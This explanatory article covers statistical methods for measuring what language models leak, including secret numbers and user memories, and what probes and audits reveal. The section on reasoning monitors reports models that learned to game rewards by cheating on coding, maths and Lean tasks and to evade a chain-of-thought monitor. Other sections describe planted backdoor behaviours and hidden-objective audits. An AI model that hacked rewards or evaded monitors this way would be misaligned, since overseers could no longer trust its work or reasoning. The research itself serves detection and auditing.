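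The nearest-neighbour rule does provide a bound in the other direction, but only with unlimited training data. If the rule is then still wrong 45% of the time about a fair yes/no property, the ideal observer must be wrong at least 34% of the time.

Statistical tests for leakage have a similar weakness. Some European passports once took a different time to answer a replayed message if it came from their own earlier session, so an attacker could track them. After researchers added padding to the response times, one test found no evidence of leakage in two of four sets of timings. On the same two sets, F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cherubin and colleagues took this as proof that attacks with those accuracies exist, but they gave no confidence intervals. They had only about 1,000 samples and tested on a quarter of them, averaging over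 100 random splits, which adds no new data. Even with 1,000 test samples, the 95% interval would be about 48–54% for the first set and 51–57% for the second. The 51% is therefore no evidence of a leak, and the 54% is weak evidence.

### Other goals and worst cases

The method also works for other gain functions. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) uses a decoder's average gain on test samples to estimate g-vulnerability. It splits the error into the decoder's shortfall from the ideal observer, which is never negative, and sampling error, which can be positive or negative. More test samples reduce only the sampling error.

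The decoder is an ordinary classifier trained on copies of the samples. Each sample is copied in proportion to the gain from each action, and each copy is labelled with that action. For the auditor for whom a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, each sample from a model with the behaviour becomes 20 copies labelled "investigate", and each sample from a clean model becomes one copy labelled "clear". The classifier learns from these copies which action is best.

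Estimates need more test samples when errors are rare and serious. Romanelli and colleagues prove a bound under which about 790 test samples are enough to estimate any decoder's accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The auditor with a 1% prior and the test that detects 90% of planted behaviours needs about 10,700 samples to estimate the expected gain with the same precision.

Maximal leakage, the upper bound on leakage for every property that affects the output only through X, is harder to estimate because a single rare value of X can change it. Issa and colleagues show that the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outputs and to 1/θ, where θ is the smallest nonzero prior probability. Without a known lower bound on θ, no finite number of samples is enough, because a value of X that has never been sampled might produce an output that no other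 value produces.

For a test with two results and a 1% prior, the general formula guarantees an estimate within 0.14 bits of the true value, 95% of the time, after about 1.1 million samples. If the auditor can plant the behaviour in half of the test models, about 22,000 samples are enough. The auditor can change this proportion because maximal leakage doesn't depend on how probable each possible value of the hidden property is. Long text answers have too many possible values for this approach, so an analyst would have to group them into a few categories. Grouping can't increase the leakage, so the result is again a lower bound.

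### Certifying a large amount of information

Another limit applies when the prior is unknown. McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method gives a valid 99%-confidence lower bound on mutual information for every possible distribution, then with N samples its bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

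This is because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the secret, so any lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. But N samples that are all different could easily come from a distribution with on the order of N² values, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N nats.

The auditor can avoid this obstacle by drawing the secrets at random, because H(X) is then known exactly. For a random 128-bit key, the auditor only has to estimate the cross-entropy, and 10,000 test samples are enough to estimate it with a margin of less than 2 bits.

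When the prior is unknown, as it is for private emails, an analyst can estimate mutual information by using cross-entropy to estimate the hidden property's entropy and its entropy given the output, then subtracting the second from the first. McAllester and Stratos tested this on artificial data with 106.3 nats of mutual information and got 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because overestimating the first entropy raises it and overestimating the second lowers it. For shuffled pairs of sentences and translations, which should share no information, the estimate was −2.64 bits.

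### Eight models with a secret number

Fairoze and colleagues planted random numbers as secrets, so the prior is known. For each model and each secret length (one, two, four or eight digits), they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per secret to each of 18 harmless prompts. They used 80% of the secrets for training, 10% for validation and 10% (about 100 per case) for testing. A larger experiment, in which each prompt depended on the digits already recovered, used 50,000 secrets.

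They compared six kinds of decoder. Two were baselines, one that always predicts the most common digit and one that counts digit frequencies. The other four were small language models they trained to read the answers and give a probability for each digit. For each model and length, they reported the best result over prompts, numbers of queries and decoders.

With one digit, the best decoders recovered every secret from six of the eight models, 99% from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano. With two digits, the initial entropy is 6.64 bits. The table gives two lower bounds on mutual information for five of the models, neither adjusted for sampling error. One is 6.64 bits minus the cross-entropy, and the other comes from applying Fano's inequality to the share of digits the decoder got right.

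| Model | Digits right | Cross-entropy | Bound from cross-entropy | Bound from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits | 6.52 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits | 6.32 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits | 5.68 bits |

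Accuracy gives the higher bound in every row, even though cross-entropy is more directly related to mutual information. For Grok 4, the bound from accuracy is four times as high.

Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. A decoder with a true accuracy below 97% would get 100 secrets right in a row less than 5% of the time, and 97% accuracy still implies at least 6.26 bits. If the decoder had been chosen as the best of 1,000 configurations by test results, the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy would fall to 90.6% and the bound on information to 5.57 bits, still well above the 4.58 bits that cross-entropy gives for Opus.

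### Always right but underconfident

The lowest cross-entropy is 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas a decoder that was always right and certain would have a cross-entropy of zero.

Fairoze and colleagues searched the same configurations separately for the highest accuracy and the lowest cross-entropy. They don't identify a single decoder and set of queries that produced both figures, either in the main text or in the appendices. But the lowest cross-entropy of any configuration for Opus was 2.06 bits, so the configuration that was always right had a cross-entropy at least that high and must have been underconfident.

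This is possible because accuracy depends only on which value has the highest probability. Choi and colleagues note that with C possible values, the correct one can rank first with a probability only slightly above 1/C. A decoder that guesses every two-digit secret correctly could therefore have a cross-entropy of almost 6.64 bits, which would put the estimated mutual information near zero.

A cross-entropy of 2.06 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 24% for the right secret, or about 49% for each digit. Suppose a decoder always assigns 49% to the right digit and 5.7% to each of the other nine. Its top guess is always right, but its probabilities imply that it would be wrong about half the time. This decoder is badly calibrated, because in a calibrated decoder, digits assigned 49% are right 49% of the time.

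An analyst can often fix this without collecting new outputs. Raising all ten probabilities to the third power and rescaling them to sum to 1 keeps their order but raises the right digit's probability to 98.6%. The cross-entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.02 bits per digit. The analyst should choose the power on validation secrets, because choosing it on the test secrets would make the estimate too optimistic.

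If a decoder can always recover the secret from each model's outputs, the mutual information is the full 6.64 bits for both models. The gap between 2.06 and 0.54 bits is thus not evidence that Opus leaks less than Gemini.

### Secrets the decoder has never seen

At two digits, all 63 distinct test values also occurred in the training data. This overlap is realistic because a real attacker can collect examples of all 100 possible values. At four digits, only five of the 98 distinct test values had occurred in training, and at eight digits none had, so the decoders had to generalise.

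The decoders still did well on some models. Their 82% success rate on Opus's four-digit secrets corresponds to at least 13.0 of a possible 13.3 bits of min-entropy leakage, before accounting for sampling error. On eight-digit secrets, the best decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41% of the digits right, including every first digit. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, decoders never beat chance at guessing complete secrets of four or more digits, but they found the first digit of eight-digit secrets over 30% of the time for Grok and 19% of the time for nano.

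In other experiments, Fairoze and colleagues kept ten of the 100 two-digit values out of training and tested only on those. For Opus, the decoder then got 43% of the digits right under the standard confidentiality instruction. For GPT-5.4 nano, it got only 4.0–5.8% right under five instructions, where chance is 10%. The decoder's cross-entropy for GPT-5.4 nano was 10.65–11.52 bits, so subtracting it from the initial entropy gives a negative lower bound on mutual information. This bound is valid but useless, because mutual information is never negative.

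The way the researchers split the data probably explains the nano results, which they describe as "anti-informative". They score their direct decoder with the true earlier digits in its input. If 47 is a test value, the decoder has never seen a secret in which 7 follows 4, so it has learned to give 7 a very low probability there. It would then get about 10% of first digits right and almost no second digits, an average of about 5%. In the story experiment, an accuracy below 50% revealed a leak, but the nano results could occur without one.

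### What the leak depends on

When Fairoze and colleagues added other two-digit numbers to the context, the decoder recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret number 54–62% of the time, but named any one of the other numbers no more often than chance.

They also measured how strongly each model avoided writing its secret. Across the eight models, those that avoided it more had lower cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly leak. Opus avoided writing its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did, yet leaked more as measured by cross-entropy.

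In the open model OLMo 3 32B Think, cross-entropy for two-digit secrets fell from 2.91 bits before post-training to 1.37 bits after it. The lower bound on mutual information therefore rose from 3.73 to 5.27 bits. The bound could have risen without the leak itself growing, if the later outputs were easier for the decoder to read.

Another experiment used 178 real requests from chatbot users and a one-digit secret. After the researchers deleted every digit from Opus's answers, a decoder using the general meaning of the text still found the secret 61.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With digits deleted from GPT-5.4 nano's answers, a decoder based on answer length was right 26.3% of the time (95% interval roughly 18–37%, from 80 test cases).

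That result affects how to read the nano figures at two digits, where the best cross-entropy was 6.62 bits and the bound on mutual information was only 0.02 bits. More training data didn't help the decoder, and the researchers concluded that no amount of spending would make nano leak. But a flat learning curve shows only that more data doesn't help that decoder on those prompts. For models that do leak, the attack can be cheap. The 10,000 queries for two-digit secrets cost $7.26 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $522.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

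### A test on user memories

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's answers reveal facts it remembers about its user. They gave Opus random selections from 15 memories in one user's profile and asked it to do everyday tasks, such as explaining a change in productivity to a review committee. The hidden property was whether a particular memory was in the context. A small language model, trained for the purpose, guessed this from the answer.

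The test detected 63.8% of the memories that were present. Its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was 0.319, so it raised a false alarm for 31.9% of absent memories. A positive result therefore doubles the odds that the memory is present.

Suppose a sensitive memory, such as a particular diagnosis, is present in 1% of contexts. Out of 10,000 contexts, the decoder flags about 64 of the 100 that contain the memory and about 3,158 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 2% of the flagged contexts contain it. A stricter threshold misses more memories but makes each flag more informative. The table compares both settings with a language model that only looks for explicit mentions.

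| Decoder | True positives | False positives | Positives that are correct, 1% prior | Positives that are correct, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, default threshold | 63.8% | 31.9% | 2.0% | 67% |
| Trained, stricter threshold | 14.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 85% |
| Looks for explicit mentions | 8.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 77% |

With a 50% prior, guesses based on the default threshold are right 66% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is at least 0.40 bits. Guesses based on the stricter threshold are right only 56% of the time. An attacker who must guess about every user would choose the default threshold, while one who wants a short list of likely targets would choose the stricter one. With a 1% prior, the best guess about any single user is always that the memory is absent, whichever threshold is used.

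## What does a probe's score or an audit's success show?

A probe's accuracy on new data is the success rate of one limited observer that guesses a property from a model's activations. Its cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how much of a good score is due to the activations and how much to the probe. Neither number measures whether the model itself uses the property. The success rate of an audit for planted goals is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing alone would succeed.

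### Has the probe only memorised the labels?

Much of the early research on probes was about grammar. A researcher would run sentences through a language model, take the activations for each word, and train a probe to predict whether the word was a noun, a verb or something else. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a probe's results depend on its own abilities as well as on the activations. A powerful probe might memorise the usual label of each word.

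Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe can memorise by giving each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They reasoned that a probe could do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 7 points, while one that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26. They found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective.

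However, the activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, and the word determines its control label, so an ideal observer would also score 100% on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

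Controls are more informative when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain the main probes' scores.

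### Why not use the best probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the highest lower bound on that information, and therefore the best estimate, however complex the probe is.

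If the activations contain no information about a property, no probe can predict it better than guessing from the prior alone on new, independent examples, except by luck. This holds even if the probe has memorised a label for each word, because those labels help only if the activations reveal the word.

But the argument implies that mutual information can't show what training achieved. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality, they can't contain more information about a property of the sentence than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different activations, they can't contain less either. The activations of BERT, the language model that Pimentel and colleagues studied, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that keeps sentences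 distinct.

The same reasoning applies to a secret in the context, since the activations never contain more information about it than the context does. A trained-in goal is different because the prompt alone contains no information about it. But the weights and the prompt together determine the activations, so an ideal observer who has both learns nothing more from a probe.

Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring how much information is lost when the activations are replaced with something simpler, such as the identity of the word. The word "love" is a noun in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", but only the context shows that it is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of the information than word identity in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations such as subject and object,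 they did so in every language, but by at most 12%.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with this equation:

cross-entropy = H(X) − I(X; Y) + the probe's shortfall

Here Y is the activations, and the shortfall is the average relative entropy between the true posterior and the probe's forecast. If one layer has a lower cross-entropy than another, it may contain more information, or the probe may come closer to the ideal forecast on that layer. A single low cross-entropy is still evidence of information, because the shortfall is never negative.

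Zhu and Rudzicz also compared Hewitt and Liang's criterion for good probes with Pimentel and colleagues' criterion across more than 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz report that the criteria "highly agree", but their standard of comparison was the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which was just 0.06 to 0.18. These figures are better evidence that accuracy and cross-entropy favour different probes than that the two criteria agree.

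### Information that a limited observer can use

One response to Pimentel and colleagues is to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. One way is to send the labels in batches. After each batch, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch.

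Suppose 1,000 fair yes/no labels take 1 bit each to encode until a probe works well, and 0.2 bits each after that. If the probe works well after 100 labels with one layer's activations, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. If it takes 500 labels with another layer's activations, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The final cross-entropy is the same for both layers, but the property is much easier to extract from the first.

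Another response is to restrict the observer. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, restate a definition that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. First choose a class of decoders, such as all linear probes. The usable information is

(the lowest cross-entropy in the class without Y) − (the lowest cross-entropy in the class with Y)

With every possible decoder in the class, this equals mutual information.

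Encryption shows how usable information differs from mutual information. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be yes or no, and a model's activations contain it encrypted with a secure public-key system. The encrypted text determines the secret, so an observer with unlimited computing power can recover it, and the mutual information is 1 bit. For decoders that run in a reasonable time, the usable information is close to zero. If a later layer decrypts the secret, the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information.

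If the mutual information is zero, even an ideal observer can't guess better than the prior, but zero usable information doesn't guarantee the same for a linear guesser. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the property is "yes" when they match. A standard linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. No such probe has a lower cross-entropy than one that always forecasts 50%, so the usable information is zero. Yet a linear rule that answers "yes" only when both activations are +1 is right three times in four, while guessing from the prior is right half the time.

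Pimentel and Cotterell's own measure, Bayesian mutual information, also accounts for how much data the observer has seen. The observer has prior beliefs about how the activations relate to the property and updates them on a fixed number of labelled examples. The measure is how much seeing the activations lowers the observer's cross-entropy, calculated with the true probabilities.

This number can be negative. In a two-value version of their example, the property and the observation are independent and each value is equally likely. The observer wrongly expects them to match with probability 2/3. Without the observation, the cross-entropy is 1 bit. With it, the cross-entropy is

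1/2 × log₂ (3/2) + 1/2 × log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits

so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The observation contains no information, and this observer would do better without it. In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, BERT's activations had a similar effect when the probe had very little training data, because it overfitted. With unlimited data, the measure approaches the mutual information if the observer's possible beliefs include the truth, and otherwise the usable information.

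Researchers still dispute what a probe's success shows. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that a probe learns from the right answers, so its success may come from those answers. They instead train the language model itself with random rewards, which carry no information about the correct answers. In one experiment, they trained two checkpoints of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%, while the earlier one's rose from 2.5% to at most 9.5%.

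Those gains are from the best of 16 runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers. The average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 percentage points, which is a much fairer measure of what training without correct answers can achieve. The averages still favour the later checkpoint.

### When accuracy and cross-entropy disagree

A probe's accuracy supports a claim about how often a restricted observer guesses the property correctly in one try, and its cross-entropy supports a claim about how good the same observer's probability forecasts are. The two measures can rank a model's layers differently. The table shows invented results for a yes/no property whose two values are equally likely.

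| Layer and probe | Guesses right | Cross-entropy | Bound on mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, always 90% confident | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Layer B, certain 76% of the time, otherwise 50% confident | 88% | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Layer A, always 99.9% confident | 90% | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |

Layer A is better for someone who must guess every time, and layer B is better for someone who can act only on clear cases, because its probe is always right when it is certain. Both probes are well calibrated, so the disagreement comes from the layers themselves. The probe in the last row makes the same guesses as the first but is overconfident, which removes almost all of the bound even though the layer hasn't changed.

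Choi and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on a speech model with 24 layers, a linear probe and one that also retrained all of the model's later layers. On early layers, retraining gave a higher estimate of mutual information about which word was spoken, but slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe.

The linear probe's estimate of the mutual information was highest in the middle layers. The true mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next, so the peak shows where a linear probe could read the word most easily. When the researchers also retrained the later layers, the estimate no longer rose towards the middle.

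### Decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it

Activations can contain information that the rest of the model ignores. This makes no difference to an attacker who wants a PIN, but an auditor who finds "deception" in the activations needs to know whether that information affects what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that a probe alone can't show whether it does.

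Amnesic probing tests whether the model needs the information. A linear probe for a yes/no property has a direction w, and the researcher removes the part of the activations h that lies along it:

new h = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) × w

The model then continues from the new activations. If its behaviour changes, the removed information probably mattered, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may have another copy of the information.

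Activation patching tests whether the information a probe reads is enough to change the model's output. The researcher runs the model on an input with the property, then copies the part of the activations that the probe reads into a run on an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the model uses the copied part. The result can depend on the layer and word position the researcher chose.

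A probe can be useful for detection without any of this. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted behaviour that appears when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Researchers took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. This direction, found without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers' explanation is that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two. The score is therefore good evidence that the probe detects this behaviour, but weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

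Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent, and against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues measure the benefit by how much an ideal monitor's accuracy rises when it is given the reasoning as well as the prompt. This increase is the additive leakage given the prompt, so the square-root bound applies to it.

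The hidden property here is a feature of the final output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. For any uplift, the reasoning must have positive mutual information with the output, but that isn't enough. With the prompt known throughout, the information splits into two parts:

I(reasoning; output) = I(reasoning; property) + I(reasoning; output, once the property is known)

All of the information may be in the last term. For example, the reasoning could reveal which variable names a program will use without revealing whether it cheats. Even if the information about the property is greater than zero, it may give no uplift, because the monitor's best guess can stay the same, as it did for the cancer test.

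A real monitor can also fall short of the ideal one in two ways. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting what the model will output after this reasoning. It is large if the model reasons in a private code. The elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging a given output, for example when a plausible excuse misleads it. Both are average relative entropies. If they add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal. This limits the loss to 20 percentage points when the total is 0.02 nats, but the bound is uninformative at 0.5 nats or more.

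A copy of the monitored model has no information gap if it predicts outputs exactly as the original does. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the main problem today because current models are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.

They tested these ideas by training models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that rewarded cheating. In a coding task, programs only had to pass two visible tests. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated theorems into the proof language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a meaningless one.

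When the researchers rewarded only task success, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks, because the models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave a cheating answer. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating.

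The researchers then added a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the output. They estimated it by comparing the output's probability given the reasoning that produced it with its average probability across 16 samples of reasoning, including that one. The coding model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but didn't stop. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on coding and mathematics, but less so on Lean.

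Mutual information did not reliably track the monitor's accuracy. While the models were under pressure to pass the monitor, the average correlation between the two during training was 0.84 on the coding task and 0.48 on mathematics. With the extra reward, it fell to 0.19 and −0.12 respectively, and on the Lean task it was always close to zero. A model can also raise the measure by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model that the reward favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of its reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter.

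The theory covers only properties of the output and the prompt. Anwar and colleagues say it may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. A planted goal that doesn't affect the current output is also a property of the model.

### What an audit's success rate means without a prior

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%.

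Sheshadri and colleagues' own AuditBench experiments are much larger. An AI agent investigated each of 56 models and then listed up to ten possible hidden behaviours. A separate model counted the audit as a success if any of them described the real one. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which has the audited model continue many varied pieces of text.

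Calculating leakage from these rates requires a baseline, which is the success rate of the best list of ten guesses that anyone could write without access to the model. Someone who knew the benchmark's 14 equally common behaviours could list any ten and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with its best tool. The agent didn't know the 14 behaviours, so its baseline should be lower. How much lower depends on which behaviours an auditor would expect researchers to plant. Flattery, for example, is much easier to guess than giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The table shows the leakage for an observer with ten guesses under several baselines.

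| Success without access | Leakage at 35.5% | Leakage at 58.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.15 bits | 5.86 bits |
| 10% | 1.83 bits | 2.54 bits |
| 30% | 0.24 bits | 0.95 bits |

The difference between the columns is 0.71 bits in every row because the baseline cancels out. Without a baseline, the experiment can therefore show that one tool is better than another on these models, but not how much either audit reveals.

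The average success rate also depends on the mix of behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The same agent would have scored higher if the benchmark had contained more models with the animal welfare behaviour. Success also depended on the training method. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest.

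Applying these rates to a commercial model raises two more problems. First, the agent could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty, so by Smith's rule for several guesses, 58.0% success with ten guesses guarantees only that an ideal observer with one guess would succeed at least 5.8% of the time. Second, the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and its instructions encouraged it to submit close to ten candidates, so a list from this agent is no evidence that a model has a hidden behaviour. Getting such evidence would require also auditing models with no planted behaviour, using an agent that could report finding nothing.

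A closed list of candidates makes the baseline explicit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on obvious examples of a candidate behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of its trainable parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up sooner. To measure this, they divide the behaviour's score after this restricted training by its score after training all the trainable parameters.

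They tested five behaviours on five models, each with one of the five planted. When they updated 5% of the parameters, every model except the one trained to leave tasks unfinished recovered nearly all of its own behaviour and much less of the others. An auditor who named the behaviour with the highest recovery would have been right for at least four of the five models, compared with one for blind guessing. That is a leakage of at least 2 bits, although with only five models the true success rate could be as low as 28%, or about 0.5 bits.

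The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model. The researchers chose those seven partly because their behaviours were already clearly visible, and the researchers trained on examples from related topics, which an auditor with no suspicions wouldn't know to choose. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports having run code. With 5% of the parameters, the method recovered 64% of this behaviour and none of two others, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search through many prompts had found the false reports but neither of the other two.

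Training too small a fraction of the parameters teaches the model nothing, and training all of them teaches it behaviours it never had. The best fraction also varied between models and behaviours, so an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to choose it without knowing the answer. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit.
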